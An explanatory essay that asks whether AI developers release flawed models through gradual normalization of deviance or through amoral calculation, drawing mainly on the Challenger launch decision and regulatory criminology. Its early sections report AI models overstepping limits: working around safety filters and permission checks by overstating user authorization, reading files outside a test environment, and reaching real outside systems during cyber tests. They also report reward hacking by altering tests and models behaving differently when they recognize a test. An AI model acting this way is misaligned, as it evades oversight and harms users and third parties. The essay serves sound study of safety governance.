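# Why AI developers release models with known flaws: normalization of deviance versus amoral calculation

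## The two explanations and the question they answer

Companies that develop AI models test them before release and regularly find dangerous or unwanted behaviour. They fix some of it and release the model with the rest, which they have recorded and judged tolerable. Disaster researchers have long asked why organizations go ahead after a warning. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, changed that debate by re-examining NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The accepted explanation had been that managers knew the danger and took the risk to keep to the schedule. Vaughan concluded that, over years of following their own procedures, both engineers and managers had come to regard the danger signs as acceptable.

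The same puzzle arises with AI models. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, together with a *system card*, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results, flaws and safeguards at release. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it registered these actions as transgressive while taking them. Some of its responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic had largely dealt with that by changing the standing instructions in its own chat application, and was working on a training fix for later models.

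Each of these was a *known flaw*, a dangerous or unwanted behaviour that someone at the developer had observed or recorded before the company released the model. Anthropic did not hide them, and its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), acknowledged that "[r]eleasing a model this capable comes with risks". The company had added filters that hand questions on topics such as cybersecurity to a weaker model, and had set them cautiously to release "both safely and quickly". The filters guard against misuse by people, so they do little about a model that acts recklessly during ordinary work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release, and that the launch came just over a week after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

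### What each explanation claims

The two explanations conflict most directly over the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, which had rubber O-rings between their segments to keep hot gas from escaping. The boosters had come back damaged from earlier flights, but the shuttle had survived each time. On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers warned NASA that cold weather could endanger the O-rings and advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. The temperature at liftoff the next morning was 36°F (2°C). Challenger disintegrated 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

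The first explanation is that the people who approved the launch were *amoral calculators*, who knowingly do harm or break a rule because the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty. Vaughan criticizes this model in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), but she first gives a plausible version of it. On this account, Congress had underfunded the shuttle programme, which therefore depended on fees for carrying commercial satellites, and more flights a year meant more income. Managers who felt that pressure disregarded the engineers and broke the rules about passing safety concerns upwards. Vaughan had believed something close to this when she began her research.

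The second explanation is the *normalization of deviance*, in which a group comes to treat repeated departures from an expected standard as normal and acceptable. On this account, nobody at NASA traded lives for the schedule. Engineers found damage they had not predicted, at first treated it as a heightened risk, analysed it, and concluded by approved methods that the boosters were still safe to fly. They did the same with the next piece of damage. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before, and over the years the amount of damage they considered acceptable grew. By January 1986, the people arguing about the cold started from the official view that the boosters were an "Acceptable Risk", NASA's designation for a component whose remaining danger had passed review.

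Both accounts include the warning and the pressure on NASA to keep launching. They differ on what the decision-makers believed at the time and how they came to believe it. In the amoral calculation account, pressure acts at the moment of choice, when a manager sees the danger but puts the schedule first. Vaughan argues that pressure acts earlier, at what she calls a "prerational level", where it shapes what people notice as a danger. Proof that a company was in a hurry, or that somebody had warned it, therefore does not settle which account is right, but evidence of what people thought the warning meant could.

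For this reason, the facts about Fable 5 can support either explanation. Someone inclined to the first will point to the share sale and the word "quickly", while someone inclined to the second will notice that reckless actions were not new. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, described rare misaligned actions (those that depart from what a model's makers intend) as potentially "very concerning". By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included, as one numbered claim in a longer argument, that expected harm from known misalignment is low. That claim looks a little like NASA's designation, but it may also be correct. No developer has a flawless model to release, and a company that measures a flaw, finds it rare and publishes the finding may have judged well.

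Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that the conditions behind the Challenger disaster are present at the leading AI companies, and that this kind of drift doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. They acknowledge that their observations are consistent with normalization but equally consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions.

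### How a model reaches the public, and where flaws come to light

Working out what a developer believed requires knowing who had seen what, and when. The details of a release vary between companies, but the steps come in broadly the same order.

The developer trains the model on a very large body of text, then trains it further to act as an assistant by scoring its attempts at tasks and reinforcing whatever scores well. During this second stage, the model may learn *reward hacking*, which means earning the score without doing the task, for example by altering a test so that faulty code passes. Staff who read the training records may see this months before release.

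Developers evaluate a model during and after training. Testers check whether it will help with weapons or fraud. They measure *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. They also try *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone plants instructions in a web page, email or file and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Developers have therefore measured many flaws by the time they release a model. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy than in the previous version, along with some minor regressions on other measures.

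A good evaluation result is weaker evidence than it looks, because models increasingly recognize tests. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) highlighted a figure for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of behavioural tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model's internal states suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this affected a real choice. Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so a flaw could remain unknown even after a thorough evaluation.

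Employees usually work with a model before the public does. Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos Preview to hold a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, and the company's later testing led it to withhold the model from general release. Internal use of Fable 5's successor exposed less serious problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident.

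Internal review comes next. Most large developers have a *safety framework*, their own published rules on which risks require which safeguards, or a halt, before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) recounts that twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and that legislators increasingly base reporting duties on these frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, covers the models that fall under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The person who found a flaw may belong to none of these bodies. "The developer knew" can therefore mean that an engineer knew or that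 the chief executive did, and the choice between the two explanations often depends on who knew.

The decision leaves much to judgement. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes Anthropic as gathering a great deal of data and then going by "vibes". In his account, each model is moderately more capable than the last, the numbers rise, and the company decides whether they have crossed a threshold. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good. Still, without a fixed number for the threshold, a manager could reach the answer they want, or the standard could slip without anyone intending it.

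Staff compile a system card's findings before it is published, so the card is a useful record of what the company had on file. In the card for Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents, and still released the model.

Monitoring and outside testing continue after release, so a developer has reports on one model before it releases the next. On 4 August 2026, eight weeks after the launch of Fable 5, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published a report on its tests of Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment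 of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Some cases only marginally fit the definition. In January 2026, an early version of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, gained unauthorized access to an outside party's system during a test that its builders had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic had the transcript, but no one there recognized what it showed until August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it, and staff found it only while gathering material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. Neither explanation fits such a case well, since both concern people who saw the warning.

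### Error and violation

Investigators often sort bad decisions into errors, where someone misjudged the danger, and violations, where someone knowingly broke a rule. Amoral calculation usually counts as a violation, although a person who calculates this way can also do harm that no rule forbids.

Normalization of deviance does not fit neatly into either category. Vaughan looked for violations at NASA because the presidential commission that investigated the accident had identified several. When she checked them against NASA's documents, she found that the managers had acted within the rules. In one of her examples, reproduced in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, commission members thought "waiving" requirements meant that managers had recklessly set them aside, but a waiver was a formal NASA procedure with its own steps. If she is right, most of what happened was not a violation.

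She calls the launch a mistake, which puts it nearer to error than to violation. A second look usually corrects a misread gauge, but NASA's engineers had looked carefully many times, and their procedures had confirmed the wrong answer because the standard they used to judge each new piece of damage had moved. The case involved a departure from what the designers expected, as in a violation, but also a sincere belief that all was well, as in an error. In her book she describes such mistakes as "socially organized and systematically produced".

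Violations are harder still to identify among AI developers, since the companies write most of the rules. Anthropic noted that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from any requirement of its safety framework, so a general release would not have broken that framework's rules. Companies also change their frameworks. In August 2026 OpenAI called its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Replacing an outdated rule can be responsible, but it can also be how a standard drifts, and checking for broken rules will not show which has happened.

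### Why the cause matters

Suppose two companies each release a model capable of causing a catastrophe. Executives at the first know this and expect to profit anyway. Executives at the second have read many reports of the same warning sign, none of them followed by harm, and think the model is safe. The danger to the public is the same, but different things would stop each company. A heavy enough penalty might deter the first, but another alarming test result probably would not, because its executives already know the model is dangerous. The second expects no catastrophe and therefore no penalty, so a larger fine would barely affect its decision. It needs someone who reads the evidence differently and whom it cannot easily ignore.

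Vaughan argues that control should aim at causes. Punishing or replacing the individuals responsible may be appropriate, she says, but it leaves in place the setting that shaped their choices, and the next people in the job are likely to repeat them. NASA was able to judge its reforms by a second accident. In 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and another crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing at launch. The investigating board, which included Vaughan, reached findings that echoed those on Challenger. Barkett and colleagues doubt that the most severe AI failures would offer a comparable chance to learn. The damage might be beyond recovery, or its causes too obscure for investigators to reconstruct, and a developer that had chosen the wrong remedy could not then try the other.

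## How the amoral-calculator model explains a dangerous decision

Researchers usually trace the amoral calculator to Robert Kagan, a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his co-author John Scholz. In the late 1970s they asked regulators and people at regulated businesses why businesses break health, safety and pollution rules. Their paper, first published in 1980, describes three theories they found implicit in the answers: economic calculation, principled disagreement and incompetence.

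In the calculation theory, an amoral calculator breaks a rule if the chance of detection and the likely penalty are low compared with the profit, as the criminologist Peter Grabosky puts it in *Wayward Governance* (1989). A company that disagrees on principle obeys most laws but defies particular rules that its managers find arbitrary or unreasonable, as an AI developer might defy a pause that it thought would only help a less careful rival. An incompetent company breaks rules because its managers don't know them or don't supervise their staff. Kagan and Scholz cite a nuclear critic's complaint about *The China Syndrome*, a 1979 film in which greedy directors suppress news of danger at a power station. The critic thought the film would have been more realistic if it had shown the chairman as an idiot rather than an ogre.

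Kagan, Scholz and their assistants interviewed inspectors and senior officials at two federal agencies, several California agencies and the city of Oakland, and joined some inspectors on their rounds. They also spoke to union officers, insurers and managers at about 20 companies, including four steel foundries, three oil refineries, two car plants and two nursing homes. In May 1978 they held a two-day workshop with enforcement officials and a few company representatives.

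They did not pick the agencies or companies systematically, and they said the answers might not be representative, so their study cannot show how common each kind of offender is. Much of the evidence for the amoral calculator also came from people describing others. Regulators described the companies they policed, and established business people who held the theory tended to have "fly-by-night" competitors in mind.

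The same conduct can also fit more than one theory. Firestone's officials did not run the full range of tests on a new line of tires, apparently in part because the sales staff wanted it on the market before foreign manufacturers took more customers. Kagan and Scholz call this a corporate blunder, though it looks like calculation. They also note that managers may break a rule for money and later convince themselves that the rule was unreasonable, so a calculated violation can start to look like a principled one.

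### The decision rule

The calculation theory comes down to one comparison. Let G be what the company gains by going ahead, F the penalty, and p the chance that it will have to pay. The expected penalty is p × F, and an amoral calculator proceeds if

G > p × F

G is the gain over the safer alternative. For an AI release, that would be the extra value of launching now instead of after a few more months of work, which may be much less than the total income from the AI model.

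Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company would earn 200 million dollars more by releasing an AI model in June than by holding it until autumn to fix a known flaw, but a regulator could fine it 600 million dollars for the early release. The company breaks even if the chance of a fine is one in three, since a third of 600 million is 200 million. If its managers put the chance at one in five, the expected penalty is 120 million and they release in June. If they put it at one in two, the expected penalty is 300 million and they wait.

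The calculation is amoral because it counts harm to others only to the extent that it leads to a cost for the company. Vaughan notes that the model otherwise follows the logic of rational choice theory, which explains behaviour by how people weigh costs and benefits.

A fine is rarely the only cost. If the company would also lose 400 million in business if it were fined, the total penalty rises to 1 billion and the break-even chance falls to one in five. Delay raises the break-even chance. Vaughan's version of the model includes the probability of delaying or avoiding a penalty, and investigations and appeals can take years. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a 600 million fine due in five years is equivalent to a fine of 600 / 1.1⁵, or about 373 million, today. It would then go ahead unless it thought a fine was more likely than not.

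| What the company expects if penalized | Value today (millions) | Break-even chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine, paid at once | 600 | 33% |
| Fine and lost business, both at once | 1,000 | 20% |
| Fine, paid after five years | 373 | 54% |
| Fine and lost business, both after five years | 621 | 32% |

In this example, five years' delay almost exactly cancels the effect of the lost business.

Kagan and Scholz saw that reputation blurs their categories, since an amoral calculator that cared enough about its long-term standing might behave like a good citizen. People who used the idea distinguished the amoral calculator by its short time horizon and attention to strictly legal costs. Kagan and Scholz cite Louis Kriesberg's research on the steel industry during the Korean War, when companies had agreed to price limits that no agency enforced. Only the smaller, more marginal suppliers routinely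 charged more. Firms with established reputations held back even though the expected fine, p × F, was zero. Either they feared for their good name or they thought profiteering was wrong, and we can't tell which from their prices.

For a dangerous product, p also combines two judgements, because a penalty often follows only if something goes wrong. It is the chance of serious harm multiplied by the chance that a penalty follows. If the managers in the example put the chance of harm at one in ten and the chance of a fine after that at one in two, p is one in 20 and the expected fine is only 30 million. The fine would have to be 4 billion for them to break even. Managers who expected no harm would put the chance of harm at zero and release the AI model on the same day as the amoral calculators.

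### Signs of calculation

Telling them apart requires other evidence. If managers did calculate, they knew harm was at least a serious possibility, and somebody weighed it against the gain, on paper or in conversation. They probably hid what they were doing, because hiding it lowers p. Their conduct should also have changed when p or F changed, for instance when an investigation began or a court sent a competitor to prison.

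Some of these signs can be missing even when a company is calculating. Concealment helps such a company only where disclosure makes a penalty more likely or larger. If the law punished hiding a flaw more heavily than having one, a calculating company would publish its flaws, so an AI developer that discloses flaws in a system card may still be calculating. A company may also have calculated without leaving a written comparison, because, as Grabosky points out, executives can arrange to remain ignorant of misconduct or avoid creating a record of what they know. In three of the Australian cases he studied, ministers said they had been unaware of wrongdoing in their departments, and in two of these their own subordinates cast doubt on the denial.

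If companies are amoral calculators, those that face similar incentives should behave similarly. Enforcement officials told Kagan and Scholz that three large oil refineries in California had sharply different violation rates, even though inspectors visited them virtually every day to check for air pollution. Their chances of being caught can hardly have differed much. They may have gained different amounts from polluting, but if they didn't, something besides calculation affected their behavior.

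### The electrical price-fixers

The best-known early evidence for the amoral calculator is a price-fixing case in which nobody's safety was at stake. On 6 February 1961, executives of General Electric, Westinghouse and other makers of heavy electrical equipment appeared in federal court in Philadelphia. *Corporations*, in the news magazine Time, reported that they had conspired for seven years to fix prices and rig bids on about $7 billion of equipment. The criminologist Gilbert Geis, in *White Collar Crime*, describes how respectable they were: several were deacons or vestrymen of their churches, one was president of the local chamber of commerce and another had organized the little league.

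Their testimony fits the model well in some respects. According to Vaughan, Geis quoted executives who said they had known the collusion was illegal and socially harmful. Time reported that L. B. Gezon, a former marketing manager at General Electric, told a Senate subcommittee, "I didn't expect to get caught", and said he had gone to great lengths to conceal his activities. In terms of the decision rule, he estimated that p was close to zero and worked to keep it there.

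The conspirators' behaviour also changed with the threat of punishment. In October 1959, while the Justice Department was investigating the industry, a court jailed four Ohio businessmen in an unrelated antitrust case. Time reported that this frightened the electrical executives, and that some agreed to testify against their colleagues in return for immunity. According to company records, bids had started to fall as soon as the government began investigating. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company whose complaint about near-identical bids had prompted the investigation, had paid $34 per kilowatt for one turbogenerator. The price of similar machines later fell to about $14, but Time attributed that drop to foreign competition and other factors, so it does not show how much the fear of prosecution lowered prices.

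Gezon's words show that he knew about the penalty and meant to avoid it, but not that he weighed it against a gain. Geis drew mainly on Senate testimony, which the executives gave after the conspiracy had collapsed, when they had good reason to care how they looked. Many had pleaded through their lawyers that they were victims of corporate policy and morality. General Electric replied that they had deliberately broken its written rule on obeying antitrust law, but according to Time, the judge thought the company mostly disregarded that rule. One executive involved reportedly called collusion "the only way business can be run".

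Vaughan argues instead that the executives were conforming to the norms of their industry, and so did not see themselves as deviant even though they knew they were breaking the law. That seems compatible with Gezon's testimony, since a person can hide something from prosecutors and still think that any sensible colleague would do the same.

Price-fixing is also an unusually easy case for the model to explain. The companies' gain came from their customers' loss, so no one who took part could think the loss might not happen. A flawed product harms people only some of the time, and the manufacturer gains nothing from the harm itself, so evidence of calculation is harder to interpret. Even the Ford memo that weighed the cost of a safer Pinto against a dollar value for human lives remains contested.

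### Seventeen cases from Australian government

Grabosky tested the idea on a more varied set of cases. He examined 17 instances of illegal or allegedly illegal conduct by Australian public bodies, from the beating of prisoners to water pollution. He found signs in only two that officials had carefully weighed risks and benefits, and he was tentative about both. The Northern Territory government's decision to bulldoze Injalka, an Aboriginal sacred site, "would appear" to qualify, and the New South Wales police's decision to start tapping telephones illegally "perhaps" did.

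Neither the Injalka decision nor the telephone tapping is a pure example of amoral calculation. By one account, officials told the minister responsible for Injalka that talks with the local people had irretrievably broken down when a compromise may still have been possible, so the minister may have been weighing the wrong options. Grabosky also treats the case as principled disagreement, because the decision openly challenged a law whose validity was in dispute. The telephone tapping went on for nearly 20 years and became a common part of criminal investigations. The officers who began it may have acted out of calculation, while those who joined later took it for granted.

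Most of the other cases had more ordinary causes. At the Electricity Trust of South Australia, the engineer in charge failed to make the proper construction procedure clear to the crew, and a fatal accident happened while the linesmen's supervisor was away from the site. At Grafton Gaol, beating prisoners had been routine for generations of officers. Across the cases, Grabosky saw little sign that the people involved had thought much beforehand about the risk of embarrassment, although several of the resulting scandals were severe.

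Two out of 17 can't be taken as an estimate of how often organizations calculate, because Grabosky chose his cases for variety, not at random, and admits a slight bias towards the more sensational ones. Public servants also lack the profit motive and the competitive market that might lead a company to weigh harm against income. The count would also miss officials who calculated but left no trace. Still, the cases show that serious and repeated harm can occur without much calculation by anyone, which is a problem for those who infer calculation from the seriousness of the harm.

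### How managers weigh risks

Researchers have also found that companies under economic strain break the law more often. This finding gives the amoral-calculator model some support, but the studies compare whole companies, so they can't show what anyone was thinking.

Some researchers studied these decisions more directly by asking managers about them, in work that Vaughan reviewed in 1998. Sally Simpson concluded from interviews that managers mostly do not think in terms of deterrence, and John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found no support for deterrence in their own interviews. Raymond Paternoster and Simpson asked people to respond to short descriptions of fictional corporate crimes and found that the prospect of punishment had some effect in some situations. These findings do not establish whether penalties reduce actual violations.

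Vaughan thinks these studies were too artificial to show much. The researchers told people that the conduct was a violation and spelled out its costs and benefits, which seldom happens at work. People answering a questionnaire also didn't face the colleagues or the dependence on an employer that shape a real decision. Her criticism is fair, but it may strengthen the case against the model, because a list of costs and benefits should encourage people to calculate, and the researchers still found only weak signs that they did.

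James March and Zur Shapira's 1987 research on how managers deal with risk raises a different difficulty for the model, because it suggests that even an amoral manager may not calculate expected costs. In Vaughan's summary, managers rely on a few key values instead of weighing all the possible outcomes. They find costs and benefits hard to quantify, and they pay more attention to how bad an outcome could be, taking fewer risks when more is at stake. Under the model's decision rule, a one-in-three chance of a 600 million fine and a one-in-100 chance of a 20 billion fine are equally unattractive, since each has an expected cost of 200 million. A manager of the kind March and Shapira describe would probably be far more afraid of the larger fine.

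Criminologists still use the calculation theory alongside others. In *The Criminology of Regulation*, Simpson and van Rooij (2026) place rational choice next to strain theory, in which market pressure and blocked opportunities push companies into illegal conduct, and theories about how easy an offence is to commit. They also mention normalization of deviance as a subject that both criminologists and scholars of regulation study. They introduce a review by Kluin and colleagues of 33 long-term studies, in which a small number of companies seemed to account for a disproportionate share of detected violations. Those companies may have had more to gain from breaking the law, but a lasting company culture could produce the same pattern.

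### Where preferences come from

Vaughan's main objection is that the model leaves out what happens before anyone calculates. It takes G, p, F and the decision-maker's preferences as given, so it doesn't explain how a manager came to regard a risk as small or why some options were never discussed. Vaughan argues that this earlier stage was the part that mattered at NASA, where people "imagined benefits, not costs" from going ahead.

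Rational choice theorists concede some of this. Michael Hechter and Satoshi Kanazawa, whose 1997 review of the theory Vaughan quotes, call its mechanisms for individual action "descriptively problematic", and she reports that they and others regret the lack of a good theory of how people form preferences. But they also insist that the theory explains outcomes by social context as well as individual action, which suggests a reply. Context can change what people believe, which alters p, and what they stand to gain or lose, which alters G and F. An engineer who has seen damaged boosters come back safely many times will think failure unlikely. A manager whose company sidelines anyone who delays a launch has a personal reason not to delay one. Given those beliefs and payoffs, going ahead is the rational choice under the rule, so culture need not be a rival explanation.

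It is a good reply, and Vaughan herself describes every one of NASA's booster recommendations as rational in its setting. But if the rule can include any belief, it fits every decision after the fact, including those of people who were trying to be careful. An engineer who trusts the boosters is choosing rationally but is not an amoral calculator, because he or she doesn't expect to hurt anyone. Defending the amoral-calculator model requires showing that the person foresaw the harm and discounted it.

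Vaughan accepts that such people exist and writes that amoral calculation "undoubtedly" explains many incidents, but she suspects it explains fewer of the famous ones than the public believes. Even in the American savings and loan scandal of the 1980s, she argues, many of the offenders may never have thought their behaviour was wrong.

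## How NASA came to accept damage to the shuttle's boosters

Vaughan's doubts about the amoral calculator come largely from the history of one type of joint. Each of the shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel cylinders filled with solid fuel that workers assembled at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida before a flight. The cylinders met at *field joints*, where a lip on one slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each joint to close the gap between the metal surfaces. Two more O-rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, chaired by former Attorney General William Rogers, traced the disaster to a field joint in the right-hand booster.

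The O-rings relied on pressure to push them into place. Putty filled the space on the inner side of the joint. At ignition, the burning fuel was supposed to drive the putty outwards and compress the air ahead of it, which would force the first ring, the primary, into the gap. The secondary ring was a backup that worked the same way. All this had to happen in a fraction of a second. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rubber rings.

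Erosion of a ring therefore meant that gas was reaching a place the designers thought it could not. Sometimes a thin jet of gas came through a hole in the putty and burned a pit in a ring that had already sealed. At other times gas got past the ring before it sealed, leaving soot on the far side. Engineers called this *blow-by*, and it worried them more than the pitting because it eroded the rubber much faster. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, described it as a race between the erosion and the sealing.

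### A joint that opened under pressure

The first warning came in 1977, four years before the first shuttle launch. Thiokol's engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They had calculated that the pressure would squeeze the joint tighter, but the metal surfaces bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, which loosened their grip on the rings. Thiokol did not believe this *joint rotation* would cause significant problems and planned no further tests of it.

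Leon Ray took the problem more seriously. He was an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. In October 1977 he wrote that making "no change" to the design was "unacceptable". In January 1979 he drafted a memo for his branch chief's signature that called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". The next month he visited two companies that made O-rings, and staff at one of them told him the gap was larger than any they had experience with.

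NASA kept the basic design but fitted larger rings and thicker shims, the thin metal strips that tightened the joint. In September 1980 it told a review committee that tests had sufficiently verified the joint. Two months later it placed the joint in category 1R, for parts whose total failure could destroy the shuttle but which had a backup. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody knew whether the backup would seal once the pressure had passed about 40% of its expected maximum. After more tests, managers at Marshall conceded in December 1982 that they couldn't rely on the backup, and they moved the joint to category 1, for parts without one. NASA required a backup for parts this critical, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch.

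Many of the people involved kept believing that the second ring would nearly always work. The commission found documents at Thiokol and Marshall that still listed the joint as 1R long after the change.

### Five steps, repeated

In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls finding that decisions about the joint repeatedly went through the same five steps. Engineers found a signal of possible danger, officials acknowledged that the risk had risen, the engineers reviewed the evidence, NASA officially accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The 1977 pressure test began the first cycle, which ended with the first flight in April 1981.

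The cycle is easiest to follow after flight 41-B, which came back in February 1984 with eroded primary O-rings in one field joint and one nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report. Before the next launch, NASA discussed the damage in its Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings that began with the contractors and ended at headquarters. Thiokol had calculated that a gas jet could burn no more than 0.090 inches into a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held at about three times the pressure of a firing motor. On 30 March NASA's senior managers agreed to fly 41-C "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". It flew a week later and also came back with an eroded nozzle ring.

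The second step, official acknowledgement, hardly took place for the erosion on STS-2, the second shuttle flight. It was the deepest erosion anyone ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster, yet nobody reported it at the senior review for the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system.

The main anomalies, with the commission's figures for the temperature at the joint, were these:

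| Test or flight | Joint temperature | What engineers found | Reason for going on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure test, 1977 | Not given | Joint opened by up to 0.052 in | Larger rings, thicker shims and later tests |
| STS-2, November 1981 | 70°F | 0.053 in of erosion on a primary ring in a field joint | Thiokol blamed holes in the putty and tested how to apply it |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 57°F | Eroded primary rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Predicted maximum of 0.090 in; a ring missing 0.095 in had sealed |
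| 51-C, January 1985 | 53°F | Blow-by in two field joints and both nozzle joints; first heat effect on a secondary ring | Exceptional cold; brief exposure to gas; backup ring |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 75°F | Nozzle primary eroded by 0.171 in and never sealed; secondary eroded by 0.032 in | The leak test had missed a bad seal; engineers raised its pressure |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by in two field joints; erosion in a nozzle joint | Nobody raised it at the senior review for the next flight |

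After 51-C, Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made blow-by more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". It also noted that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history, which made a repeat seem unlikely.

Engineers in Utah discovered the damage from 51-B on 25 June 1985, when they took the nozzle joint apart. By then another shuttle had flown. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal status for problems serious enough to need attention before every flight. He then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger.

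His reason for continuing was that the leak test had used too little pressure. Before a flight, technicians pumped air into the space between the two rings to check that they sealed. At 100 pounds per square inch, the putty could hold the air in even if the primary ring was not sealing. At 200, the air would always break through the putty and expose the fault, so the engineers adopted the higher pressure for the nozzle.

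Air that breaks through the putty leaves holes that let in jets of hot gas. In the commission's flight record, one of the eight pairs of boosters that NASA recovered before 41-B had field-joint damage, compared with six of the 15 from 41-B onwards, when the field joints had the 200-pound test. The share of flights with damage at the nozzle rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88% as the test pressure went up. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew about this effect and accepted more erosion in exchange for greater confidence that each ring could seal. That trade was defensible, but it also gave them an innocent explanation for damage that was becoming more common.

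### How the limit moved

Before the first flight, the standard allowed no gas to reach the rings. After 41-B, it allowed up to 0.090 inches of erosion, about 5% below the depth that Thiokol had tested. When 51-C came back with blow-by, Thiokol described it as consistent with its existing erosion data. The one-page chart that NASA's senior managers saw before the next flight labeled it an "acceptable risk" and cited the 41-C review. Engineers could now cite the March 1984 decision as a precedent instead of making the argument again.

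The damage on flight 51-B should have been harder to accept. The erosion was 0.171 inches deep, almost twice the old predicted maximum and more than twice a revised prediction of 0.070 inches. Mulloy explained that the prediction applied only to a ring that had sealed, and this one never had. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked him why a failed analysis of the nozzle had not made him doubt the analysis of the field joint. He said the field joints already had the stronger leak test.

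Another member, Robert Hotz, suggested that NASA had become willing to fly with more damage as the damage grew. Mulloy asked whether he meant the case in which the primary ring had failed to seal. Hotz said yes, and Mulloy agreed. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, testified that by then the booster project no longer classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not log new cases for his office.

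Richard Feynman, the physicist on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette" because NASA took each safe return as a reason to lower its standards a little. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers supported each decision with calculations and laboratory tests as well as safe returns. She is right that they did substantial analysis and testing, although they did some of it after the damage it was meant to explain.

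### What Vaughan found in the archives

Vaughan had wanted an example of misconduct by an organization that did not seek profit, to compare with corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence. She expected it to take only a chapter. She gave up that plan thirteen months into the project, after checking the three most controversial violations the commission had alleged and finding that in all three cases NASA had followed its own rules.

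She then reconstructed every decision about the boosters from 1977 on. According to her 2004 article, the archive held more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents. It also held about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60% of the people interviewed had never testified in public. She used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the engineering risk assessments for every shuttle launch. She put off interviewing the five main NASA managers until 1992, when she knew enough to ask them questions the commission had not asked. The first interviews lasted four to eight hours each.

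Many of Vaughan's findings concerned NASA's vocabulary. Feynman had been astonished to see "acceptable risk" on the booster charts, but he and his colleagues had looked only at those charts. Vaughan found the phrase on charts for other parts of the shuttle too, and traced it to a 1981 NASA document, *The Acceptable Risk Process*, which set out the review behind it. The commission took a launch constraint to mean that the shuttle must not fly, but Vaughan read it as a requirement for an extra review, which Mulloy's waivers recorded.

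In a July 1985 memo, Boisjoly warned that a field-joint failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Vaughan argues that this sounded less alarming inside NASA, where "catastrophe" was a formal category covering more than 700 shuttle parts. This is one of her less convincing readings, because Boisjoly also wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight.

Vaughan attributes the commission's errors to haste. It had three months, and its members relied on briefings from investigators and searched the documents by keyword. Of the 15 working engineers who took part in the meeting the day before the launch, the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. Vaughan had most of a decade and could read the documents in order.

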